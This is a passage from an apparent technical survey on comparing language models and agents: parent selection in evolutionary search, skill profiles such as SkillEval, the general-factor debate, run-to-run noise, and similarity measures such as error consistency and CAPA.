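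In all four pools, the best improver was not the parent with the highest test score. This is weak evidence against choosing high scorers, because if improvement were unrelated to test score, the best improver would still differ from the top scorer in all four pools about 32% of the time ((3/4)⁴ ≈ 0.32). Measuring improvement also puts high scorers at a disadvantage, since they have less room to improve and a parent that was lucky in its test has a higher score for its offspring to beat. A top scorer with a small gain might still produce the best agent.

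Wang and colleagues applied three selection rules to each pool: the Hyperagents rule, GEPA's per-task rule, and A-Evolve's rule, which picks the parent with the highest average score. The rules used results from the training or validation tasks, not the test scores. The table gives each rule's average chance of picking the best parent, compared with 25% for a random choice.

| Benchmark | Harness | Average of the three rules | Average gain of the best parent's offspring |
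|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | MiniSWE | 17.5% | −2.0 points |
| Banking | Codex | 8.8% | +19.6 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | MiniSWE | 59.5% | +4.0 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Codex | 55.7% | +1.5 points |

The rules did worse than chance on banking and much better than chance on terminal tasks. In the banking pool, every parent's offspring were worse on average than the parent, so the "best" parent was the one whose offspring declined least.

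Wang and colleagues don't report separate results for the per-task and aggregate rules, but some can be inferred from the averages. A-Evolve's rule picks one parent unless there is a tie, so its chance of being right is either 0% or 100%. A correct choice would have raised the average of the three rules to at least 33%. The average was lower than that in both banking pools, so A-Evolve's rule must have been wrong there. It was almost certainly right in both terminal pools. Otherwise the other two rules would have needed to average 89% in one pool and 84% in the other, and the Hyperagents rule spreads its choices too widely for that when parents have similar scores.

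Together, the per-task rule and the Hyperagents rule therefore average 26% and 13% in the two banking pools, and 39% and 34% in the two terminal pools. So the aggregate rule probably beat the per-task rule on terminal tasks. On banking tasks, the per-task rule could have done better only if it sometimes picked the right parent. Ties in the validation scores could change these conclusions. Four pools with about 20 validation tasks each are too few to provide good evidence for either rule.

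Full runs gave a slightly different result. Wang and colleagues ran GEPA and A-Evolve for 20 generations in all four settings, then tested the final agents eight times on the complete benchmarks. GEPA's agents had higher average success rates in every setting, by 1.9 and 1.4 points on banking and 0.5 and 0.1 points on Terminal-Bench 2. However, the methods also differ in how they analyse failures and which new agents they accept, and GEPA's searches cost 1.5 to 2.1 times as much.

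Per-task records also show what an agent loses when it improves. All 16 final agents in the study solved some tasks that the starting agent had never solved in eight attempts, and failed every attempt at some that the starting agent had solved. One agent gained 13 banking tasks and lost 10, while its average success rate on banking rose by 5.2 points. Wang and colleagues therefore designed a method that still picks the parent with the highest average but breaks ties in favour of the one that has got worse on the fewest tasks. It achieved the highest average success rate in all four settings, but they also changed three other steps of the search, so the contribution of the tie-break is unknown.

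## Profiles between single tasks and whole benchmarks: SkillEval and skill slices

A skill profile gives a model one number for each skill, such as solving equations or keeping to a word limit. It is shorter than a skill vector and more detailed than a list of benchmark scores. It can group tasks across benchmarks, so a chemistry question that needs algebra can count towards the same skill as a question from a mathematics test. As a descriptor, a profile would be less noisy than results on single tasks and finer than CycleQD's bins.

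### Averaging over slices

Moayeri and colleagues used profiles of this kind to compare GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had GPT-4o write a step-by-step solution to each of 46,000 tasks from 12 benchmarks and name the skill behind each step. Tasks that share a skill form a slice, and a model's value for the skill is its accuracy on that slice. This produced 278 slices with at least 100 tasks each. They checked GPT-4o's labels by mixing them with random skills and asking three other models which ones were relevant. These models accepted 94.1% of GPT-4o's labels, and about the same share when GPT-4o had got the task wrong.

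A model's low average on a skill slice can come from weakness in a different skill, because many tasks need more than one. Suppose a model passes 9 of 10 tasks that need only algebra, but 2 of 10 that need both algebra and geometry. Its accuracy on the algebra slice is 11 out of 20, or 55%, even though its weakness is probably in geometry.

Moayeri and colleagues therefore also tested skills one at a time. Each step of a GPT-4o solution ends in a claim, which they turned into a probing question. For example, "The notes are B and E" became "What are the notes?" They chose the 20 skills with the lowest slice accuracy, 20 around the median and the 20 with the highest, and wrote 20 questions for each skill. Each model answered every question five times. If its answers contradicted one another, at least one had to be wrong. Contradictions were more common on skills with lower slice accuracy (correlation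 −0.675).

This supports the slices as a measure of which skills are hard, but it is weaker evidence that they measure how models differ. Each data point was one model's result on one skill, so skills that are hard for every model, such as reading musical notes, could produce the correlation on their own. Picking skills from the two extremes also tends to strengthen a correlation. A routing test provides better evidence of differences between models. It sent each task to whichever of the three models had done best on the relevant skills in other tasks, and accuracy was up to 3.2% higher than with a single model.

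### How SkillEval assigns tasks to skills

Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillEval*, replace the slice average with a statistical model that can divide the blame for a failure among several skills. They used the results of 3,811 language models on 9,523 tasks from five benchmarks: MATH, BBH, GPQA, MuSR (reasoning about long stories, such as murder mysteries) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check, such as word limits). SkillEval assigns tasks to skills in three steps:

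1. GPT-4o-mini reads each task and lists the skills it needs. The prompt asks for specific phrases and forbids general ones such as "logical reasoning". This gave 13,276 different phrases.
2. An embedding model turns each phrase into a list of 768 numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings have similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then merges the most similar groups until 100 are left.
3. A table called the Q-matrix records the result, with a row for each task and a column for each cluster. An entry is 1 if any of the task's phrases fall in that cluster, and 0 otherwise.

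Each task belongs to 1.5 clusters on average. One cluster, about nested statements that may be true or false, contains 1,880 tasks, a fifth of the total, while 36% of clusters have fewer than ten. Some cluster names are imprecise. For example, the "quadratic formula" cluster includes a question about the domain of $\sqrt{\sqrt{x^2-16}-3}$, which doesn't require that formula.

Three human annotators checked whether the task needed the listed skill in 780 of the assignments, and a majority accepted 83.6% of them. They did not check whether the list left out any skills. The number of clusters seems to matter little for prediction, since results were almost the same with 50 to 500 clusters.

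### From passes and fails to mastery

Cognitive diagnosis models come from educational testing, where the aim is to find out which skills a student lacks. SkillEval's version calculates the probability that model $i$ solves task $j$ as

$$P(s_{i,j}=1)=\sigma\Big(f\big(\alpha_j(\boldsymbol{\theta}_i-\mathbf{d}_j)\odot\mathbf{q}_j\big)\Big)$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\theta}_i$ is the model's profile, a list of 100 mastery values between 0 and 1, and $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the task's difficulty on each skill. The task's row of the Q-matrix, $\mathbf{q}_j$, multiplies the differences between mastery and difficulty entry by entry ($\odot$), which removes the skills that the task doesn't need. $\alpha_j$ sets how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A small neural network $f$ combines the remaining values, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. The network has no negative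 weights, so higher mastery cannot lower the predicted chance of success.

Training adjusts the mastery values and the rest of the model to fit its predictions to the recorded passes and fails. In the algebra example, the nine passes on pure algebra tasks would raise the estimate of algebra mastery, so low geometry mastery would better explain the failures. SkillEval estimates a task's difficulty from its text, so it can predict results for tasks that no model has attempted.

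Some tasks need all of their skills, while for others any one is enough. The Q-matrix doesn't distinguish the two kinds, because both have a 1 for every skill involved. An older cognitive diagnosis model, DINA, assumes that a task always needs all of its skills. SkillEval's network instead learns from the results how skills combine. Arda and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks, for which they grouped the language models by the skills they had mastered:

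| Task | First skill | Second skill | Neither | First only | Second only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book trading (BBH) | Following a sequence of events | Tracking who trades what | 10% | 33% | 22% | 74% |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | Keeping to a word count | Adapting dialogue in Urdu | 12% | 97% | 42% | 93% |

On the book-trading problem, the first skill alone raises the success rate by 23 points and the second alone by 12. Models with both skills succeed 74% of the time, much more than the 45% they would reach if the gains added up. One would expect this if the task needs both skills.

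On the instruction-following task, models with only the word-count skill do at least as well as models that also have the Urdu skill. Arda and colleagues conclude that either skill is sufficient. The results support this better for the word-count skill than for the Urdu skill, because models with only the Urdu skill succeed just 42% of the time. Perhaps the task mainly tests word counts, and models that can handle Urdu dialogue tend to be somewhat better at everything. General ability could also explain part of the book-trading result, because models that master both skills are probably stronger overall.

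### What the profiles predict

Arda and colleagues compared SkillEval's predictions with those of two other methods, 2PL and IRTNet. 2PL, a standard model from test theory, gives each language model a single ability value. IRTNet gives each one between 232 and 1,024 ability values, but these have no names. The table shows the AUC, which is the chance that a method gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen pass than to a randomly chosen fail. Guessing would score 50%.

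| Method | New results on known tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2PL | 86.2% | Not possible |
| IRTNet | 81.4–81.7% | 75.0–75.4% |
| SkillEval | 81.7% | 72.2% |

With one ability value per model, 2PL predicted results on known tasks better than SkillEval did with a hundred. This is not a fair test of profiles, because 2PL learns each task's difficulty from the results, while SkillEval estimates it from the task's text. On unseen tasks, IRTNet scored about three points higher than SkillEval.

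SkillEval compared models better than IRTNet did. Its predictions of the models' scores on unseen IFEval tasks correlated with the actual scores at 0.97, against 0.72 for IRTNet. Its profiles were also much more stable. When Arda and colleagues retrained SkillEval from a different random start, the mastery values for each skill had an average correlation of 0.96 with the earlier ones. For IRTNet, the correlation was about zero, and at most 0.43 after rotation to match the earlier values as closely as possible. A search that compares models by their profiles would need this stability, because otherwise retraining could change which models look alike.

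In a routing test on 1,905 unseen tasks, SkillEval picked the model with the highest predicted chance of success for each task, and the chosen models solved 65.7% of them. The strongest single model, chosen on the training tasks, solved 61.6%, and routing with IRTNet solved 63.1%. Much of SkillEval's gain may come from identifying which benchmark a task belongs to. On MATH, for example, the strongest model overall solved 37.5% of the tasks, while the model that 2PL ranked highest solved 53.0%, close to SkillEval's 54.2%. Using the better of these two models on each benchmark would have solved 64.1% of tasks overall. That choice relies on hindsight, but it suggests that finer skills added only one or two percentage points.

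The strongest model failed about 732 tasks. Arda and colleagues also count 723 of these that were each solved by at least one model with no more than 13 billion parameters. Lucky guesses probably account for a good part of these successes, because there are thousands of models and many of the tasks are multiple-choice.

The profiles don't always carry over to new kinds of task. When Arda and colleagues left MuSR and IFEval out of training, routing solved 41.0% of IFEval tasks, less than the 43.7% solved by choosing models at random.

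### The general-factor objection

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain such correlations. If a single general factor explains most of the differences between models, a profile of 100 skills adds little information beyond overall accuracy. The distance between two models' profiles or skill vectors would then mainly show how much better one model is than the other.

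Several recent analyses find a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used principal component analysis, a related method, and found that the first component explained 90% of the variance for 19 models on five benchmarks. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 models on 19 parts of BBH. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance the parts shared, and Kearns interprets it largely as a proxy for model size.

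*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports a weaker version of the pattern. The first component captures about half the variance, and the second is only borderline significant. The second component reflects strength at agentic tasks (those a model carries out over many steps) and weakness at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models score highest on it.

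Other studies find more structure beneath the general factor. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) supports a single factor but also finds leftover correlations related to content, such as one between a mathematics benchmark and a knowledge test that includes science and mathematics questions. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) extracts eight factors from the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks, and shows that two models with almost the same rating from human users, 1322 and 1316, have quite different profiles. But its method added factors until they explained 85% of the variance, so one factor could still be much larger than the rest.

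SkillEval's results partly support the objection. Arda and colleagues estimated profiles for 200 new models and checked how well the profiles predicted which tasks each model would pass. The average AUC was 0.68 when they used no answers from the models, which gave all 200 the same profile, and 0.69 when they used 7,618 answers from each. Knowing a model's individual strengths hardly improved the predictions, although rough estimates of task difficulty may have limited the improvement.

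In a second check, Arda and colleagues tested whether mastery of a skill predicts accuracy on unseen tasks that need it, beyond what a model's other scores predict. The table gives the correlation that remained after they controlled for those scores, averaged across models. For comparison, they also shuffled which tasks belonged to which skill within each benchmark.

| Scores already taken into account | Real skills | Shuffled skills |
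|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy on each of the 5 benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
| Accuracy on each of 38 subtasks | 0.021 | Not reported |

The profiles therefore contain some information that overall accuracy and whole-benchmark scores lack, but they add almost nothing to the average scores on the benchmarks' own 38 subtasks. For these benchmarks, a search could use the subtask averages as its descriptor and get most of the same information without labelling any skills.

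### Do these results apply to specialists from one base model?

How much a general factor explains depends on which models are in the sample. Suppose a model's score on a skill is the sum of its general ability and an unrelated strength or weakness in that skill. If the two parts have variances $\sigma_g^2$ and $\sigma_s^2$, general ability explains a share of

$$\frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2+\sigma_s^2}$$

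In a varied sample of models, general ability might have a standard deviation of 15 points, or a variance of 225. If the specific part has a variance of 75, general ability accounts for 225/300, or 75%, of the total variance. In a group of similar models, general ability might have a standard deviation of only 5 points, or a variance of 25. With the same specific variance, its share falls to 25/100, or 25%.

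Real benchmark data shows signs of this effect. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but warns that a wide range of release dates raises such figures, because models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any test. Krakauer also split the models by period, using four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. The drop is weak evidence because the later group is so small.

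The models in an AC/DC run are much more alike in general ability than the models on a public leaderboard. They have the same number of parameters, and the final eight from the Qwen2 run had fairly similar scores on the synthetic tasks. But their specific strengths may also vary less, because they share a base model and the same few seeds. The general factor's share could therefore be smaller or larger than on a leaderboard.

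Controlling for model size weakens the general factor but doesn't remove it. When Kearns did this, the average correlation between the parts of BBH fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The models still came from many different base models, so some could have been better than others of the same size at nearly everything.

In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) come closer to the case of specialists. They controlled for the base model in the results of more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks, and identified three capabilities: general problem-solving, instruction following and mathematical reasoning. Models that share a base model therefore still differ along more than one dimension. In their account, however, general problem-solving contributes to instruction following, which contributes to mathematical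 reasoning, so the three capabilities are not independent.

Fine-tuning can also change one skill without changing the others in the same way. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed individual task results from a leaderboard with more than 4,000 models, many of them fine-tuned or merged from a few base models. It found a general factor and a smaller separate factor for each benchmark. Models with ten times as many parameters scored 1.05 units higher on the general factor but 0.08 units lower on the instruction-following factor. Models tuned to follow instructions scored 1.82 units higher on the instruction-following factor and 0.22 units lower on the general one.

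Arda and colleagues found a similar pattern in 81 pairs of base models and their instruction-tuned versions. After tuning, average estimated mastery was higher on 38 skills, lower on 36, and little changed on the rest. Most of these changes were small. Only 14 were statistically significant after correction for the number of skills tested, and 11 of those were gains, mostly in instruction following.

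The general factor may exist because developers try to improve everything at once. Epoch AI contrasts this with the possibility that a single underlying ability determines performance on all benchmarks. If developers' choices are the main cause, the factor should be weaker among specialist models, which are each trained for one kind of task.

The objection also affects symmetric distances more than AC/DC's one-sided difference, because differences in general ability mainly widen the gap between two models' totals, and that gap inflates only the symmetric distance. Researchers could run a factor analysis on the task results of the models in one AC/DC archive to find out how much structure remains among specialists.

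## When two skill vectors differ by chance or by ability

A language model that takes the same test twice usually produces two different skill vectors, because it generates text partly at random. Two models with the same abilities would therefore still be some distance apart. High accuracy also limits this distance, because two models that each solve 98% of a test can differ on at most 4% of it, however different their strengths are.

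### Two runs of one model

Suppose a model solves a task with probability $p$. Two independent runs differ there if one passes and the other fails, which has probability

$$p(1-p)+(1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

The chance that two runs of a model differ on a task is 0 if the model always or never solves it, and peaks at 1/2 when the model solves it with probability $p = 0.5$. If a model has $p = 0.5$ on 60 of 250 tasks, the size of AC/DC's active pool, and always or never solves each of the others, two runs differ on 30 tasks on average, or 12%.

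The number of tasks on which two runs of the same model differ varies from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of about 3.9 tasks. A second model that differs from the first on 33 tasks may therefore be no more different than another run of the first, while a difference of 45 would be hard to attribute to chance. A search for the largest distances needs a stricter threshold, because 24 runs of the first model form 276 pairs, and the most distant pair would typically differ on about 40 tasks.

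Repeated runs provide a baseline to subtract. If models $i$ and $j$ solve a task with probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$, one run of each differs there with probability $p_i(1-p_j)+p_j(1-p_i)$. The average of the two models' differences from themselves is $p_i(1-p_i)+p_j(1-p_j)$. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

$$(p_i-p_j)^2$$

which is zero only if the models are equally likely to solve the task.

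For example, a model J might match the first model on its 190 certain tasks and always solve the other 60. The two models would differ on 30 tasks on average. Two runs of the first model also differ on 30 tasks on average, while two runs of J never differ, so the baseline is (30 + 0)/2 = 15. Subtracting it from the raw distance leaves 15 tasks. If those 60 tasks were coin flips for J as well, the raw distance would still be 30, but the baseline would also be 30 and the corrected distance would be zero.

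To estimate the baseline, an evaluator can run each model $n$ times and count its passes, $c$, on each task. The share of pairs of runs that differ on the task is $2c(n-c)/(n(n-1))$. This takes a lot of computation during a search, since five runs of AC/DC's eight offspring would require 10,000 answers per generation instead of 2,000. Repeating the test for a few models would at least show how large the noise is.

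Chance often accounts for a large share of the difference between two models' skill vectors. Wang splits the variance of the difference between two models into prediction noise (between runs) and data noise (between questions). For two equally accurate models, the two variances add up to the share of tasks on which single runs differ. On MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. The variance from data noise was therefore less than a quarter of that from prediction noise, so at least four-fifths of the differences between two equally accurate models' vectors would be prediction noise. For two models trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from data noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise, which puts the share of prediction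 noise at around 97%. Evolutionary systems mostly compare closely related models like these.

The proportions of prediction noise and data noise depend on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8, but smaller at 0.2. At a temperature of zero, repeated runs of the same model are nearly identical, so the baseline almost disappears. But a merged model with slightly different weights could still answer differently wherever two answers are almost equally likely, so a baseline from runs at zero temperature may be too low for comparing related models.

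Repeat runs of one model should also be done under the same conditions as the runs used to compare models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates, and some models' runs used different versions of the prompt. Answers from the same run then tended to err together, and this shared error accounted for up to 11% of the variance in errors for six of the models. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no detectable tendency for groups of questions to be right or wrong together when one model's answers were drawn independently. The tendency appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples. An evaluator can avoid both problems by using the same prompts for every model and a new seed for every question.

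### How repeatable are current models?

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture. Each model answered every question six times. The table gives the paper's estimates for five of the models, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four | Right four times in four | Tasks on which two runs differ |
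|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 0.2–0.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 1.6–2.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 3.2–4.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.8% | 90.9% | 75.8% | 7.6–10.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 15.5–20.7% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gets at least one of four tries right on 83.6% of the questions and all four right on 52.6%, so its results are mixed on the remaining 31%. Two tries picked at random from a mixed set of four differ half the time if the split is three to one, and two-thirds of the time if it is two to two. Two runs of the model should therefore differ on about 16% to 21% of all questions.

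The strongest model gets almost the same results on every run here. It fails few questions, and it gets nearly all of those wrong every time, so a single run describes it well. The weakest model's results change between runs on more tasks than those of the model in the 250-task example. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their trial models had failed, so these models may be more consistent on easy questions in general than they are here. But a search would normally use harder tasks, which models more often pass on some runs and fail on others.

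The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three close variants. In a stricter test, a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly, four times each. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on this test. Much of the drop occurs because a model has more chances to fail. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 93.8% of individual questions correctly all four times. If its failures on different questions were independent, it would pass 77.4% of families, compared with the 80.5% it actually passed.

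Those two figures would be further apart if failures came from a missing skill, because a model that failed one question would usually fail its variants too, and many more families would pass than compounding predicts. But among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions. So a model can score 0 in every run because of the question's particular wording or picture, even if it has the skill. Variants of the question can reveal this when repeated runs can't. A vector that records the share of each family's questions that the model solves would be less sensitive to such quirks.

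Ali found that the largest pattern in 24 models' multiple-choice results, beyond overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. When the options changed places, the pattern followed the letter, not the question. Most of it came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, but it shows that skill vectors can differ consistently for reasons other than ability.

### Why distances shrink as scores rise

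Now suppose that noise is not a problem and that two models have accuracies $a$ and $b$. If their results are independent, so that passing a task says nothing about whether the other model passes it, they differ on a share

$$d_{\text{ind}} = a(1-b)+b(1-a)$$

of the tasks. The table compares this with the smallest and largest shares that the two accuracies allow.

| Accuracies | Smallest possible difference | If independent | Largest possible difference |
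|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 50% and 90% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 90% and 90% | 0% | 18% | 20% |
| 98% and 98% | 0% | 3.9% | 4% |

If two models each solve 90% of tasks and their failures are independent, they will differ on 18% of tasks on average. The same difference between two models that each solve 50% means their failures overlap considerably, because independent failures would produce a difference of about 50%. If a population improved from 50% to 90% on a fixed set of tasks while its models' failures remained independent, the average distance between models would fall by almost two-thirds. This fall could be mistaken for a loss of diversity, although the rise in accuracy alone would have caused it.

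Two other distances between independent models also shrink as both accuracies rise from 50% to 90%. The cosine distance that GEA uses is $1-\sqrt{ab}$, which falls from 0.5 to 0.1. AC/DC's one-sided difference, at equal weights, is $a(1-b)$, which falls from 25% to 9%. AC/DC partly avoids the problem by replacing easy tasks with harder ones, which keeps accuracies away from 100%.

### Correcting agreement for chance

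A standard remedy is to compare the observed agreement with the agreement that two independent models would show. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) did this for image classifiers and people, with a measure called error consistency:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of tasks that both models pass or both fail, and $c_{\text{exp}} = ab+(1-a)(1-b)$ is the same share for independent models. For skill vectors that differ on a share $d$ of the tasks, the formula reduces to

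$$k = 1-\frac{d}{d_{\text{ind}}}$$

The score $k$ is 1 for identical vectors, 0 for independent ones, and negative for vectors that differ on more tasks than independent ones would. In the twelve-task example, A, B and C each solve half the tasks, so any two of them would differ on 6 tasks on average if their results were independent. A and C differ on 2, which gives $k = 0.67$, and A and B differ on 8, which gives $k = −0.33$.

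Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended this measure to multiple-choice questions. Error consistency counts two failures as agreement even if the models chose different wrong options. Their measure, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), counts only matching options. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its final choice. It keeps the formula for $k$ but changes both terms:

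$$c_{\text{obs}} = \text{average over questions of}\ \sum_o p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\,\bar p_2+\frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1}$$

In these formulas, $p_1(o)$ is the probability that model 1 gives to option $o$, $\bar p_1$ is the average probability it gives to the right option, and $m$ is the number of options, which is the same for every question here. Dividing by $m-1$ accounts for the chance that two independent models pick the same wrong option.

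Suppose the twelve tasks have four options each and every model assigns all its probability to one option. A and C both pass 5 tasks and both fail 5. Their expected agreement is 0.25 + 0.25/3, or 0.33. If they choose the same wrong option on all five shared failures, they agree on 10 of the 12 tasks and CAPA is 0.75. If they choose different wrong options on all five, they agree on only 5 tasks and CAPA is 0.125. Error consistency is 0.67 in both cases. CAPA computed from skill vectors is the same as error consistency, because the vectors contain only two possible outcomes, pass and fail, and no probabilities. Evaluators who want to distinguish between wrong answers therefore need to keep each model's answers as well as its passes and fails.

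Correcting a similarity score for accuracy doesn't remove the effect of noise. Two identical models that give each option a 50% probability on a series of yes-or-no questions have observed and expected agreement of 0.5, so their CAPA is 0. Noise also limits how high error consistency can be. Based on the figures in *Humanity's First Exam*, two runs of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite would have a $k$ of only 0.52 to 0.64, compared with about 0.94 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A score of 0.6 between two models could therefore mean that they are quite different or that they are as similar as two runs of the same model.

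The correction also assumes that every task is equally hard. Suppose two models always solve 50 easy tasks, and each independently has a 50% chance of solving each of 50 hard ones. Both score 75% on average and they differ on about 25 tasks, while the formula predicts 37.5. This gives $k = 0.33$, even though the models are alike only in which tasks are easy for them.

The measure also depends partly on accuracy. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that the range of possible values depends on the gap between the two accuracies, and that the measure is undefined when both models are perfect. It becomes sensitive to single tasks well before then. If two models each solve 98% of 544 tasks, each fails about 11, and every failure they share raises $k$ by about 0.09.

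### Do models fail the same tasks?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also matched more often in this way, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

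Models may also choose the same wrong answer for reasons other than shared flaws. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, which may lead better models to choose them. Their measure considers only questions that both models failed, so it leaves out how often two models fail the same task, which matters more for skill vectors.

In Wang's results, the variance of the difference between two models is close to $p(1-p)$ across many benchmarks, where $p$ is their accuracy. Two equally accurate models therefore differ on about half as many tasks as independent models would, which corresponds to $k \approx 0.5$. But Wang's statistical model of how difficulty varies across questions predicts that two runs of the same model would also differ on about $p(1-p)$ of the tasks. By this estimate, many pairs of equally accurate models differ hardly more than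 two runs of the same model do. Specialists with deliberately different training could be an exception.

Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models overlapped more on both MMLU-Pro and BBH. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with models from other developers in the same band. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions than on easier ones, so Goel and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

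The 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam* are much newer, and their failures also coincide. In families where at least three models failed, the worst question accounted for an average of 61% of the failed answers. The figure would have been 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random question in the family. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which received 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three questions combined. All four questions in a family require the same reasoning, so the models seem to share difficulties with particular details, not just with whole skills.

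Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how much such overlap matters. If two models fail with probabilities $f_1$ and $f_2$ and their failures have correlation $\rho$, both fail with probability

$$f_1f_2+\rho\sqrt{f_1(1-f_1)\,f_2(1-f_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap expected from independent models, and the second is the effect of correlation. For two equally accurate models, $\rho$ equals $k$. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether statements were true. On average, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false statements. Independent errors would account for 9.3 percentage points of this, and correlation added the other 4.0.

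Improving accuracy can reduce shared failures more than increasing diversity does. If two models each fail 30% of tasks and their failures have a correlation of 0.25, both fail 14.3% of tasks. Reducing the correlation to 0.15 lowers that to 12.2%, but keeping the correlation at 0.25 and reducing each model's failure rate to 25% lowers it to 10.9%.

Choosing models from different families had even less effect. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairs from different families had a lower error correlation than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but only slightly fewer shared errors (8.9% against 9.8%). With another type, pairs from different families again had a lower correlation, but slightly more shared errors (8.9% against 8.4%).

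*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found no clear effect of model family on how strongly models' errors correlate. After averaging each model's errors on a question over several runs, it found correlations of 0.64 to 0.67 between models. Averaging removes much of the run-to-run noise, so these figures better reflect the overlap in the models' knowledge. They are based on how far estimates were off, so they are not directly comparable with correlations between passes and fails.

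### Which measure for which purpose?

Suppose that, of ten tasks, a weak agent solves only task 1 and a strong agent solves tasks 1 to 9. They differ on 8 tasks. They have one success in common, so their cosine distance is $1-1/\sqrt{1\times 9}$, or 0.67. The weak agent's one-sided difference is 0, because it solves nothing that the strong agent fails. The table adds two other pairs for comparison.

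| Pair | Tasks that differ | Cosine distance | One-sided differences | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (task 1) and strong (1–9) | 8 | 0.67 | 0 and 8 | 0.02 |
| Two middling agents (1–5 and 5–9) | 8 | 0.80 | 4 and 4 | −0.60 |
| Two strong agents (1–9 and 2–10) | 2 | 0.11 | 1 and 1 | −0.11 |

The one-sided difference is the best of these measures for deciding which models to keep or add to a team, because it is the only one that shows that the weak agent adds nothing to the strong one. However, it becomes small at high accuracy. Each of the two strong agents in the last row contributes just one task, but that task is the only one the other fails. Dividing the difference by the number of tasks the other agent fails corrects for this and gives 100% for that pair. Gorbett and colleagues use a similar ratio, the share of the more accurate model's errors on which the other model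 disagrees. It was about 40% for their probes.

The number of differing tasks is more useful than the one-sided difference for finding near-copies or checking how much an update has changed a model. A one-sided difference of 0 could come from either a copy or a much weaker model, but the weaker model would differ on many tasks. The evaluator should first subtract the number of tasks that differ between repeated runs of the same model, because otherwise even an exact copy would seem different.

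Cosine distance compares only successes, which helps when most tasks are too hard for every agent. If the test had 90 more tasks that neither the weak nor the strong agent could solve, their cosine distance would still be 0.67. The share of tasks on which they differ would fall from 80% to 8%, and error consistency would rise from 0.02 to 0.19, because both measures treat shared failures as agreement. But cosine distance makes agents with few successes look unusual, so it needs to be paired with a separate reward for performance, as in GEA.

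Error consistency, or CAPA where the answers are available, is suitable for comparing pairs of models with different accuracies, or benchmarks of different difficulty. It is a poor way to choose which models to keep. The weak and strong agents, with accuracies of 10% and 90%, score 0.02, which is the highest score possible for those accuracies. Independent agents would score almost the same, even though here the strong agent solves everything the weak one does.

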